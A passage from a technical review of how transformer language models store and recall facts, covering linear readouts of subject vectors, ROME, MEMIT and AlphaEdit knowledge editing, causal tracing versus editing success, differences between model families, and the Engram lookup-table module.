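| All final answers in the subject's vector | 4 | 8,758 | 8,750 in the first layer |
| Intermediate answers written out | 1 | 97 | 70 |

Writing out the steps helps because each intermediate answer becomes a new input token. Once the model has written "Joachim Sauer", the name of Merkel's husband, it looks up the embedding for that name, which contains his birthplace, so Merkel's vector no longer has to include it. Each hop becomes a single-hop question, and the vector needs only a couple of extra entries per hop to keep track of positions.

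Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a lower limit for models that don't write out the steps. Let $D$ be the number of bits in one embedding and $W$ the number of bits in the attention and MLP weights. One part of the limit is

$$W \ge p\,\big[R^k(\log_2 N - 1) - D\big] - RD, \qquad p = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{2R^{2k}} \right\rfloor$$

The bracket is the information in one subject's $R^k$ answers, minus what fits in that subject's vector. The weights have to supply the rest, and $p$ is the number of subjects for which the proof can guarantee separate sets of answers. The proof supports the trade-off for very large $N$ but is weak for realistic numbers. With 5 relations and four hops, $p$ is zero until there are more than 780,000 subjects. With fewer subjects, the table shows what these constructions require, and a better one might require less.

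In their experiments, one-layer models with 256 dimensions and trainable embeddings learned to answer questions of up to four hops about 2,048 subjects almost perfectly when they wrote out the steps. Without the steps, accuracy fell sharply as the number of hops and relations grew. The researchers attribute this drop to lack of room in the vectors. Too few layers could also explain it, since both of their constructions for answering without steps use one layer per hop and these models had only one. The models that wrote out the steps were also trained on every intermediate answer, so they didn't have to discover the steps themselves.

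### Linear readouts in pretrained models

A language model's embedding table usually has no row for a full name like "Angela Merkel", so if the model uses superposed vectors, its early layers have to build them. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for such vectors in five open models with up to about 14 billion parameters, using 4,610 people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. For each relation, they trained a linear probe to turn the subject's vector into the output vector of the answer's first token. At the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes ranked the right token first in the whole vocabulary for 65 percent of the facts about people and 40 percent of those about films. On a separate set of facts from Wikipedia, probes on three of the models were right 53 to 55 percent of the time, compared with 14 to 18 percent for always guessing the most common answer.

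The researchers call these tests preliminary. The probe for people scored 0.70 at its best layer in Llama-3.1-8B, but it already scored 0.44 on the bare embeddings of the names, using a measure that gives partial credit for ranking the right answer near the top. Separate embeddings for "Angela" and "Merkel" can hardly contain many facts about one person, so part of the probes' success must come from clues in the name or from answers that are common. The tests also didn't check whether the models use the information the probes found.

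Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, had already done a causal test on GPT-J. They asked whether everything the model does between the subject's vector $s$ and its final vector $o$ comes down, for a given relation, to one linear map:

$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

To get this map's $W$ and $b$ without training, they calculated how a small change in $s$ would change $o$ for eight example subjects and averaged the results. The averages underestimated the true change, so they multiplied $W$ by a constant $\beta$ of 2.25.

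Of the 47 relations they tried, which covered grammar and common sense as well as facts, 48 percent had a map that matched the model's own prediction for most subjects. For capital cities, the map matched about 85 percent of the time. The researchers also ran the maps backwards to calculate how Miles Davis's vector would have to change for the map to give "guitar" as his instrument. With the changed vector, GPT-J continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar". Averaged over all relations, these edits succeeded 81 percent of the time. They show that the directions in the map affect the answer, which a probe's success does not show.

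The maps can recover a fact that the model fails to state. When a prompt repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, GPT-J nearly always gave the false answer and gave the true one only 2 percent of the time. Applying the linear map to the subject's vector ranked the true answer first in 54 percent of these cases.

The maps matched the model much less often when Hernandez and colleagues applied them to the bare embeddings, so the early layers have to add something first, as Geva, Bastings and colleagues describe. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* that the lookup view and the geometric view can both be right. Early and middle layers could look up a subject's attributes and write them into its vector, and the geometric view would describe the finished vector from which the relation selects.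 This seems the most sensible reading of the evidence so far, though it means that being able to read facts from a vector is little evidence of how they got there.

### Places and dates

Some answers are numbers, and for these a linear readout would place entities along an axis. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of almost 40,000 places from the vectors at their names in Llama-2 models. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the linear probe explained 91 percent of the variation in position, and a more flexible nonlinear probe explained 93 percent. Linear probes explained 84 percent of the variation in the year historical figures died, but only 36 percent of the variation in position for places within New York City.

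A probe could do this even if the model had no map. If the model's vectors recorded only which country each place is in, the probe could learn every country's coordinates during training and put each place at the centre of its country. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random guessing would give 50 percent. In the largest model, the figure was 7 percent when the country was in the probe's training data and 16 percent when it was not. The probe tended to put the missing country in roughly the right direction from the others but at the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real map, since features for larger regions could produce the same result.

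They also found single neurons that track time or place. In the 7-billion-parameter model, fixing one time neuron at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, film and book. The model therefore uses at least some of this information.

### Relations without a good linear map

Linear maps work badly when the answers are names of people or companies. For the chief executives of companies, none of the methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched GPT-J's prediction more than 6 percent of the time, although the model named 69 of the executives correctly. In OLMo-3-7B, a newer model, Rohweder and colleagues found a match of 87.5 percent for capital cities but only 7.5 percent for people's fathers. The match for mothers was also far below what the team's measure of the subject vectors predicted.

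Some high scores are also less impressive than they look. All these studies check only the first token of the answer. OLMo's answers about which university a person attended began with "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a map can match that token without any information about the person. A relation with two possible answers, such as the gender of a name, is similarly easy to match.

Rohweder and colleagues think the difference comes mainly from the subjects' vectors, not the relations. They measured how strongly each vector pointed to the answer after the prompt "{} is known for", which names no relation. Across 28 relations, this predicted how well the linear maps worked, with a rank correlation of 0.74. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. On this account, a country's vector points strongly to its capital, but a person's vector usually points only weakly to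 their father because few people are known for who their father is.

How often a fact appears in the training data probably matters too. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) counted how often subjects and answers appeared together in the training data of three models. Edits based on the linear maps worked better for pairs that appeared together more often, with a correlation of 0.82. Edits became almost perfectly reliable once the average pair in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. Whether a model reached this number early or late in training made little difference. Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker correlation of 0.46 in the newer OLMo model, but they measured how well the maps matched the model's predictions, not how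 well edits worked.

A model can recall facts without such a map. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84 percent of stars, but edits worked for only 44 percent. Stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average. Merullo and colleagues leave open how the model recalls these facts. Either a separate lookup for each star or a nonlinear code in the star's vector would fit the results.

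The method may also miss some linear maps. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained probes to match a model's answer probabilities and found linear structure that the method of Hernandez and colleagues had missed. They tested properties of sentences, such as tense and truthfulness, so this doesn't show whether the relation between a company and its chief executive would also look more linear. The results also depended on the model and the wording of the question.

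Even a linear map that decodes a relation well may not correspond to a separate fact in the vector. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied the map for each relation to the subjects of all the others. Several maps worked well on relations they were not made for. A map from capital cities to countries shares a general "country of" property with a map from dishes to countries. Ravfogel and colleagues' construction gives every relation its own block, which is reasonable for random facts, but in a real model, Merkel's nationality, mother tongue and former office may all draw on the same information about Germany.

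## Does knowing where a fact is stored tell you where to change it?

If a model stores a fact in a specific place, changing the weights there should change the fact and little else. Locate-then-edit methods follow this idea. They use causal tracing or a similar method to choose one or more MLP layers, then calculate new weights for those layers so that the model gives a different answer. When such an edit succeeds, researchers often take it as evidence that the chosen layers store the fact.

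### How ROME changes one association

ROME, the rank-one editing method of Meng and colleagues, treats the matrix $W_2$ of one MLP layer as an outer-product memory. To change the model's answer for Angela Merkel's mother tongue to "English", ROME needs a key $k$ that represents Merkel and a value $v$ that produces the new answer.

To get the key, Meng and colleagues put short random texts in front of the name, record the activity of the layer's neurons at the name's last token, and average the results. To get the value, they use gradient descent to search for an output vector that makes "English" likely when it replaces the layer's normal output at that token. They also penalize vectors that change how the model continues "Angela Merkel is a".

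The matrix now has to return $v$ for $k$. It currently returns $Wk$, so the update must add the difference, $v - Wk$, whenever $k$ comes in. An outer product $uk^\top$ can do this. Multiplied by $k$, it gives $u$ times the number $k^\top k$, so $u$ has to be $(v - Wk)/(k^\top k)$. The new matrix is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

For any other query $q$, the output changes by

$$(v - Wk)\,\frac{k \cdot q}{k \cdot k}$$

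The edit has no effect on keys orthogonal to Merkel's, and it disturbs all others in proportion to their overlap with hers.

In the earlier example of three mother tongues, Merkel's key is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), Gates's key is orthogonal to it, and Macron's key, (0.7, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1), has an overlap of 0.8 with it. Suppose the memory initially returns exactly the right language for each person. Changing Merkel's output from German, (1, 0, 0), to English, (0, 1, 0), requires adding (−1, 1, 0). Macron's output changes by 0.8 times that, from (0, 0, 1) to (−0.8, 0.8, 1). French still has the highest score, but a second edit of this kind to someone else could push English above it.

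ROME reduces this interference by taking other keys into account. It replaces $k$ in the update with $C^{-1}k$, where $C$ is the sum of the outer products of all the keys with themselves:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

If $C$ contains just the three keys in the example, the corrected update leaves Macron's output unchanged. (Three keys don't fill four dimensions, so the calculation needs a pseudoinverse.)

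| Query | Before the edit | After the plain update | After the corrected update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkel | German 1 | English 1 | English 1 |
| Gates | English 1 | English 1 | English 1 |
| Macron | French 1 | French 1, English 0.8 | French 1 |
| Merkel, inaccurate: (0.7, 0.3, 0.7, 0.3) | French 0.67, German 0.47 | English 1, French 0.67 | French 0.67, English 0.47 |

As the last row shows, protecting Macron means that a slightly inaccurate query no longer produces the new answer, because the corrected update is weaker in directions that Merkel's key shares with Macron's. In a real layer the protection is also incomplete, because there are far more keys than dimensions and Meng and colleagues can only estimate $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text.

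Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements they built for this purpose. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one for nearly every edited prompt and for 96.4 percent of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects whose correct answer is the old one, the old answer was more probable than the new one in 75.4 percent of cases after editing, compared with 78.1 percent before. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced this figure to 40.4 percent. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, roughly where causal tracing had found its early site. The researchers took this as confirmation that those layers store facts.

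### From one edit to thousands

ROME makes one edit at a time, and the disturbances add up. MEMIT, which *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* introduced, calculates many edits together. It looks for the update $\Delta$ that gives the smallest total squared error on the new facts and a sample of old keys:

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, those of $R$ are the differences $v - Wk$, and $C_0$ is a weighted version of ROME's $C$. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, it computes the vector the subject should have after layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the missing change, layer 4 a fifth of what is left, and so on through layer 8. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7 percent of the edited questions and 89.7 percent of rephrased ones. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, those figures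 were only 21.0 and 19.6 percent, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27.0 to 0.9 percent.

AlphaEdit, a method from 2025, adds a stricter rule. It samples keys whose outputs should stay the same and allows only updates orthogonal to all of them, so no update, however large, can change those outputs. In the three-person example, with Gates and Macron as the keys to preserve, this gives the same result as ROME's corrected update.

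Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main results for 2,000 edits on the original three models. In Llama 3 8B, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 99.3 percent of the edited prompts. But the guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and the score on similar subjects fell from 89.5 to 69.0 percent. Among newer models, AlphaEdit worked on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Gemma-2-2B, possibly because Gemma rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. It also failed on Phi-3, but Phi-3's scores were close to random even before editing, so the test may be at fault.

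With 5,000 edits, the success rate fell to between 48 and 49 percent in all four models that Suresh and Hariharan tested at this scale. Success means the new answer is more probable than the old one, so this rate is close to chance. At 10,000 edits GPT-J was back at 97.8 percent, and they don't know whether this recovery is real. After only 2,000 edits, the models often wrote incoherent text. A fault in the published code caused part of the problem, but the text stayed incoherent after they worked around it.

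It also matters whether a method makes edits one after another or calculates them all together. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that both MEMIT and AlphaEdit fail on Llama 3 8B after 2,000 sequential edits, while a single calculation covering 10,000 edits still works. The paper also derives a sequential method that gives exactly the same weights as calculating all the edits together. Much of the damage from sequential editing therefore comes from how the updates accumulate, so a model's collapse after many edits is weak evidence about how it stores facts.

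The usual tests of whether an edit leaves other facts alone are also unreliable. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested an unedited Llama 3 8B on 2,000 such questions from ZsRE, another common dataset. The model's answer matched the dataset's on only about a third of them. Yet a standard score that checks each token of the expected answer was almost as high for the questions the model got wrong (37.6 percent) as for those it got right (40.6 percent). The model earns much of that score by completing familiar phrases, such as "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", so an edit could erase facts without lowering the score much.

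### Tracing hardly predicts which layer to edit

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing and editing by averaging over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared them fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They traced each fact with windows of five MLP layers, then used ROME to insert a false answer at one of nine layers, from the first to the last. To score an edit, they divided the rise in the new answer's probability by the largest rise possible:

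$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}}{1 - P_{\text{before}}}$$

If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should score higher at layers with a large tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in scores each factor could explain:

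| Used to predict the rewrite score | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| The tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These percentages need care because the average score was above 96 percent at every layer except the last. Most of the variation therefore probably comes from the last layer's failures, leaving little else for tracing to predict. But the nearly uniform success is itself a problem for localisation, because tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet ROME could change them at layer 6. The result also held for rephrased prompts, for GPT-2 XL and for ZsRE.

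Inserting a false answer may be the wrong test, since the new answer could be stored anywhere in the model. Hase and colleagues therefore also tried erasing and strengthening facts, using four editing methods. In the task closest to causal tracing, they trained the model to give the right answer even with noise added to the subject's embeddings. Tracing results predicted editing success slightly better in that task, but they explained at most an extra 3.2 percent of the variation in any task.

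Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with truthfulness, a general behaviour rather than a single fact. Earlier researchers had used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model, and had made its answers more truthful by changing the output of those heads. When Wang and Veitch made the same kind of change to 16 random heads, the effect was much weaker, which seemed to confirm the location. But when they used training to find the best possible change for each set, the random heads did about as well as the chosen ones, and both nearly matched the result of training changes to all the heads. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them were each enough alone.

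ROME optimises its value vector until the layer's output produces the new answer, regardless of what the layer did before. Its success shows that the rest of the model can use an answer inserted at that layer, but not that the old answer was stored there.

### Why editing works in so many places

One reply to Hase and colleagues is that causal tracing may be too noisy for individual facts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower with three differently worded prompts and got layers 12, 16 and 20. Such noise would hide a real relationship between tracing and editing. In some models, tracing results averaged over many facts do match editing results better. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, the layers with strong average tracing effects were also the best to edit in LLaDA, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, another diffusion model,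 the correlation was only 0.33, and editing worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing suggested.

In practice, the gain from tracing seems small. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing the layers of Gemma 3 chosen by tracing with editing its last three layers. Success on the edited facts was 95.2 percent with tracing and 94.8 percent without. Tracing did about four points better on a stricter test of whether the edit carried over to related questions, but about two points worse on a similarly strict test of whether other facts stayed unchanged.

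Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer could override what other layers contribute if its signal is strong enough to outweigh the old answer in the residual stream. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But they note that a transformer usually performs much worse when its layers are swapped around, so it should matter where information enters the stream.

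Based on their minimal paths, Hochman and colleagues suggest instead that an edit works when it intervenes at a necessary stage of the model's processing, whether or not the fact is stored there. They have not tested this with edits. One could test it by editing each fact once at a layer on its path and once at a layer the path skips, then comparing the results.

The proposal doesn't easily explain why edits also work in late layers. In LLaMA and Qwen, the first paths usually end early, while ROME worked in GPT-J as late as layer 25 of 28. These are different models, but the override explanation seems to fit the late edits better. Later positions still read the subject's vector after a path has ended, so an edit may work as long as it changes the vector before the last position has finished reading it.

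### What happens to related facts

If an edit makes a model give "English" as Merkel's mother tongue, it isn't obvious what else should change. Perhaps the model should now say that she grew up in Britain, or perhaps only that her parents spoke English at home. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) avoided this uncertainty in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* by inventing a world in which the consequences of every fact are clear.

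Nishi and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on walks around three rings, each containing the same 2,048 entities in a different random order. In each ring, the relations name the entity one to four places away in either direction. The model recalled 94 to 99 percent of the facts and did about as well on relations that it could only infer from their opposites. It also answered 79 to 94 percent of new questions that combined two relations. When they plotted the model's internal vectors, the entities formed rings.

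They then used ROME to move one entity's neighbour to a position one to four places away. The table shows the effect on relations in a ring that ROME was supposed to preserve:

| Distance between old and new answer | Fall in recall | Distortion of the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 points | 1.8 |
| 2 | 66.7 points | 20.8 |
| 3 | 75.5 points | 25.3 |
| 4 | 75.4 points | 27.3 |

The distortion compares all the distances between entities before and after the edit:

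$$R = \frac{\lVert D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}}\rVert}{\lVert D_{\text{before}}\rVert}$$

where $D$ is the table of distances. Nishi and colleagues call the destruction of the ring representation shattering. Even edits that corrected the model's own mistakes cost about 22 points of recall on average, and the models with the most distorted vectors lost the most accuracy ($r^2 = 0.905$).

$R$ rises both when a ring breaks and when it only grows. If an edit tripled every distance, $R$ would be 2 even though the ring was intact. Values above 20 mean that some distances became enormous, so the edits may have done damage by producing extreme vectors as well as by rearranging them. The plots show that the rings did break up, but a two-layer model also has few places to confine an edit's effects.

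Nishi and colleagues found a milder version in Llama 3 8B, whose vectors for the months form a ring. They used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about the order of the months, for example that August comes eight months after January. The further the false month was from the right one, the more the ring deformed and the lower the model scored on a general reasoning test. This is a severe case because all 36 edits concern the same twelve months. It doesn't show that a single edit to Merkel's mother tongue would distort a map of people.

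Shattering fits the geometric view, but editing a lookup table could cause similar damage. Under the update formula, an edit disturbs another entity more when the change is larger and when the two entities' keys overlap more. Neighbours on a ring have similar vectors, so their keys probably overlap, and a more distant answer probably needs a larger change. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could compare edits that change the weights by the same amount but move the answer by different distances.

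Edits can also change too little. After ROME has changed the model's output about the Space Needle, the reverse statement, which goes from Seattle to its landmark, needs a second edit. When Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL's other text about him did change, describing him as a physician who had invented a vaccine. But they warn that an edited model makes up such plausible details without evidence, so this text doesn't show that the model has inferred what the new fact implies.

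General rules may need edits in several places. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules in GPT-J and found that formulas and verbal descriptions depended most on layers 2 to 4, while worked examples depended most on layers 13 to 15. Its editing method therefore changes both groups of layers. If the tracing is right, editing only the early layers could leave a model that outputs the new formula but still calculates with the old one.

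### Old answers that come back

An edit can pass all the usual tests and still fail in a different context. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. In their example, a version of Llama 3 8B edited to name a new US president gives the old answer if the prompt begins with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" Other prefixes repeated the old answer or gave a Wikipedia summary about it. With the summary, the old answer came back in 55 percent of cases after ROME edits, 53 percent after MEMIT and 73 percent after AlphaEdit. These rates overstate how common the problem is, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases where it had occurred.

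They then looked for the source of the old answer. At the last token of the subject, the prefix had weakened the new answer, but it still ranked above the old one in the early layers, so the edit was still in place. The old answer came in later, when certain attention heads added it at the last position.

That route might be a second copy of the fact, as the distributed view would predict, and Xie and colleagues attribute the old knowledge to particular directions in the heads' output matrices. But every prefix contains the old answer, so the heads may just copy it from the prompt, much as GPT-J repeated false statements in the experiments of Hernandez and colleagues. A useful control would put a third, unrelated name in the prefix. If the edited model answered Biden much more often than it gave the unrelated name, that would be good evidence that the old fact had survived.

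### What a successful edit is evidence for

On the lookup view, a successful edit shows that an MLP layer can hold an entry the rest of the model can use, but not that the original entry was in that layer. Edits succeed at nearly every layer, which is evidence against each fact being stored in a single place, though it is consistent with the conjecture of Meng and colleagues that any middle MLP layer could store any fact.

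If a model has several routes to a fact, an edit may succeed by blocking or outweighing them. The old answer should then sometimes return when a prompt leads the model to use a route that the edit missed. Superficial edits fit this pattern, but they are only suggestive evidence until someone rules out that the model is copying the old answer from the prompt.

The geometric view's predictions about editing depend on its form. If an entity's position determines all its relations, changing one answer should disturb others, as it did in the rings. If a subject's vector is a sum of separate answers, an edit could replace one without disturbing the rest, as in Ravfogel and colleagues' small models. Changing Merkel's mother tongue without disturbing other answers would therefore be evidence against the first form but not the second.

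Removing a fact would be a better test of location than inserting one, as long as the researcher doesn't optimise the change to produce a particular output. An edit optimised to erase "German" can work by adding a signal that suppresses the word. If resetting a few weights to neutral values made the model lose Merkel's mother tongue in every wording and every task, but keep her birthplace and everyone else's language, that would be strong evidence that those weights had stored the fact.

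## Does the architecture decide where facts are recalled?

ROME and MEMIT change MLP layers because causal tracing pointed to those layers in GPT models. If other models recall facts elsewhere, these methods change the wrong weights there, and the lookup view describes only some models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues) looked for such differences across 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. The DeepSeek models are Qwen and LLaMA models that DeepSeek trained further to imitate its reasoning model R1.

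### Three tests of the same models

For each model, the researchers took 100 facts that it completed correctly and ran three tests at the last token of the subject.

The restoration test is ordinary causal tracing. In most GPT and LLaMA models, restoring the outputs of early MLP layers clearly raised the answer's probability. In Qwen models and the DeepSeek models built on them, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect.

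The severing test follows Meng and colleagues in restoring the subject's vector while freezing the attention or MLP outputs in their corrupted state. The table shows how much of the restored vector's effect four models lost when the researchers severed the layers where the effect was most concentrated:

| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
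| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test, Qwen depends on its MLP layers about as much as LLaMA does, and hardly at all on attention.

For the knockout test, the researchers set the attention or MLP outputs of five consecutive layers to zero. They then repeated Geva, Bastings and colleagues' count of subject-related words among the top 50 tokens, this time including near-synonyms. Knocking out early MLP layers greatly reduced the count in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. In the two Qwen-based models, knocking out early attention also greatly reduced it.

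Choe and colleagues trust the knockout more than the severing test. They argue that information can get around a blocked attention layer, whereas severing an MLP layer interrupts the processing directly. They conclude that Qwen-based models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

But the three results don't have to conflict. Early attention in Qwen might write something into the subject's position that the MLP layers need before they can add attributes. Restoring attention would then help, severing the MLP layers would undo the benefit, and knocking out attention would leave the MLP layers without a usable input. Qwen would then need early attention but could still store its facts in the MLP layers.

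Early attention gathers "Angela" and "Merkel" at one position, which could supply that input, but assembling names can't be the whole explanation for Qwen's attention effect. The effect remained when the researchers repeated the restoration test with 100 subjects that were only one token long. An attention head can also read its own position and transform the information there, and Geva, Bastings and colleagues had already found heads whose weights link subjects to answers. Qwen's attention layers therefore plausibly store some facts, but none of these tests isolates that storage.

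The difference between model families may also be smaller than it appears. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo traced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found that its main early site of fact recall was in the MLP layers, with attention second.

### Architecture or training data

To find the cause, Choe and colleagues compared the models' designs. In the table, MLP width is the number of neurons in each MLP layer, and grouped-query attention means that several heads share the same keys and values.

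| Model | Main site | MLP width | Heads in total | Attention type | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Early MLP | 6,400 | 1,200 | Standard | 50,257 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Early MLP | 8,192 | 512 | Grouped-query | 128,256 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Early MLP | 14,336 | 1,024 | Grouped-query | 128,256 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Early attention | 8,960 | 336 | Grouped-query | 151,936 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Early attention | 13,824 | 1,920 | Grouped-query | 152,064 |

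Neither MLP width nor the number of heads separates the families, because Qwen models have both small and large values of each. Attention type doesn't either, because LLaMA and Qwen use the same type. Only vocabulary size separates all the Qwen models from the others, but LLaMA's vocabulary is much closer in size to Qwen's than to GPT-2's, and LLaMA still behaves like GPT-2.

The paper's abstract nevertheless attributes the split to architecture. That goes further than the evidence, because each family also has its own training data and methods, and the researchers suggest that training may contribute. The DeepSeek models can't be used to separate the two effects, because each inherited both its architecture and its original training from the model it was built on. The one built on LLaMA behaves like LLaMA and most of those built on Qwen behave like Qwen, which shows only that further training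 on R1's output didn't erase the pattern.

There are exceptions within families too. GPT-2 Large relies on early attention more than its smaller and larger siblings do. In the knockout test, LLaMA-3.2-3B's largest loss came from removing early attention. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on Qwen gave inconsistent results. Training small models with Qwen's and LLaMA's designs on the same text, then repeating the training on different text, could separate the effects of architecture and training data.

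### Models that do not write from left to right

Diffusion language models differ from all of these in how they are trained and generate text. They start with a fully masked answer, predict every masked token at once, keep the predictions with the highest probability, and repeat for the tokens that are still masked. Every position can attend to every other, so even the vector at "Merkel" can depend on words that come later.

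Park and Jo paired two diffusion models with ordinary models of the same size and depth: LLaDA-8B with LLaMA-3-8B, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B. All four had the familiar early MLP site, but in the diffusion models its effect was weaker and spread over more layers, even for facts that both models in a pair predicted with equal confidence.

Dream is weak evidence that the recall site doesn't depend on writing order, because it was trained starting from Qwen2.5's weights and could have inherited the site. LLaDA is better evidence because it was trained from scratch. However, these results come from restoring several layers together, and *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* found that restoring a single MLP layer in LLaDA has almost no effect. Early-MLP recall doesn't seem to require left-to-right training. Similarly, the geometry of the path-star graphs didn't require attention,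 since it also formed in Mamba.

Even when two architectures recall facts at the same site, an edit that works in one can fail in the other, evidently because of how the model writes its answer. Park and Jo found that edits to diffusion models failed much more often than edits to ordinary models when the new answer was several tokens long. They had optimised each edit for a fully masked answer, but a diffusion model writing "Inter Miami" passes through a state in which it has filled in only one of the words. Including such states in the optimisation restored much of the lost performance.

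### A lookup table inside the model

In all these models, researchers have to infer where the facts are. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, instead gave a transformer an actual lookup table, in a module called Engram. It works in four steps:

1. At each position, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring differences such as capital letters. In the standard example, if every word is one token, these are "Angela Merkel" and "of Angela Merkel".
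2. Fixed formulas called hash functions convert each sequence into row numbers, one in each of eight tables. Two sequences may land on the same row in one table, but they rarely do so in all eight.
3. Engram joins the 16 rows into one vector, $e$, and compares it with the residual stream, $h$, to calculate a gate between 0 and 1.
4. It multiplies the retrieved content by the gate and adds the result to the residual stream.

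Leaving out a small smoothing step, the last two steps are

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h)\cdot \mathrm{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\, W_V e$$

where $d$ is the length of $h$, $\sigma$ is here the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and "norm" rescales a vector to length $\sqrt{d}$. The gate acts almost like a switch. With 2,560 dimensions, a cosine similarity of 0.05 between the two vectors gives a gate of 0.93, and −0.05 gives 0.07. This lets the model ignore a row that doesn't fit the context.

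Memory layers are an older design with a similar aim. They also contain a large store of keys and values, but the model searches it with a query computed from the residual stream. If earlier layers had worked out that "the first woman to lead Germany" was Merkel, a memory layer could find her entry. Engram chooses its rows from the tokens alone, so this description would lead it to different rows than her name would.

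Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model. Both had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion of them per token and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. The researchers made room for 5.7 billion Engram parameters by cutting the number of experts the router could choose from in each layer from 72 to 55.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Without Engram | With Engram |
|---|---|---|---|
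| PopQA | Facts, many about obscure subjects | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH | Reasoning | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 |

Surprisingly, the lookup table improved reasoning more than factual recall. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the work it saves the early layers. They cite an earlier study in which a model took six layers to get from "Wales" to "Diana, Princess of Wales". With Engram, the vectors for names at layer 5 resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without it. This supports the suspicion that many of the early layers on Hochman and colleagues' paths assemble the name.

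The table can't replace the rest of the model. In smaller experiments, Cheng and colleagues took the parameters that a model leaves idle on any given token and varied how many went to Engram and how many to experts. Giving Engram 20 to 25 percent worked best, and giving it much more made the model worse.

### Updating facts in the table

Each row of the table belongs to particular words, so the right place for an edit should be easier to find there than in an MLP layer. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has 31.4 billion of its 68.5 billion parameters in a similar table. LongCat looks up the last two, three and four tokens and averages the results with the current token's embedding, without a gate.

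As in ROME, Cai and colleagues first search for a change to the subject's vector that produces the new answer. They then divide this change among the entries for the token sequences that end at the subject's last token. They aim for updates whose sum is close to the desired change, but they penalize large updates, more heavily for short or common sequences because more sentences use them.

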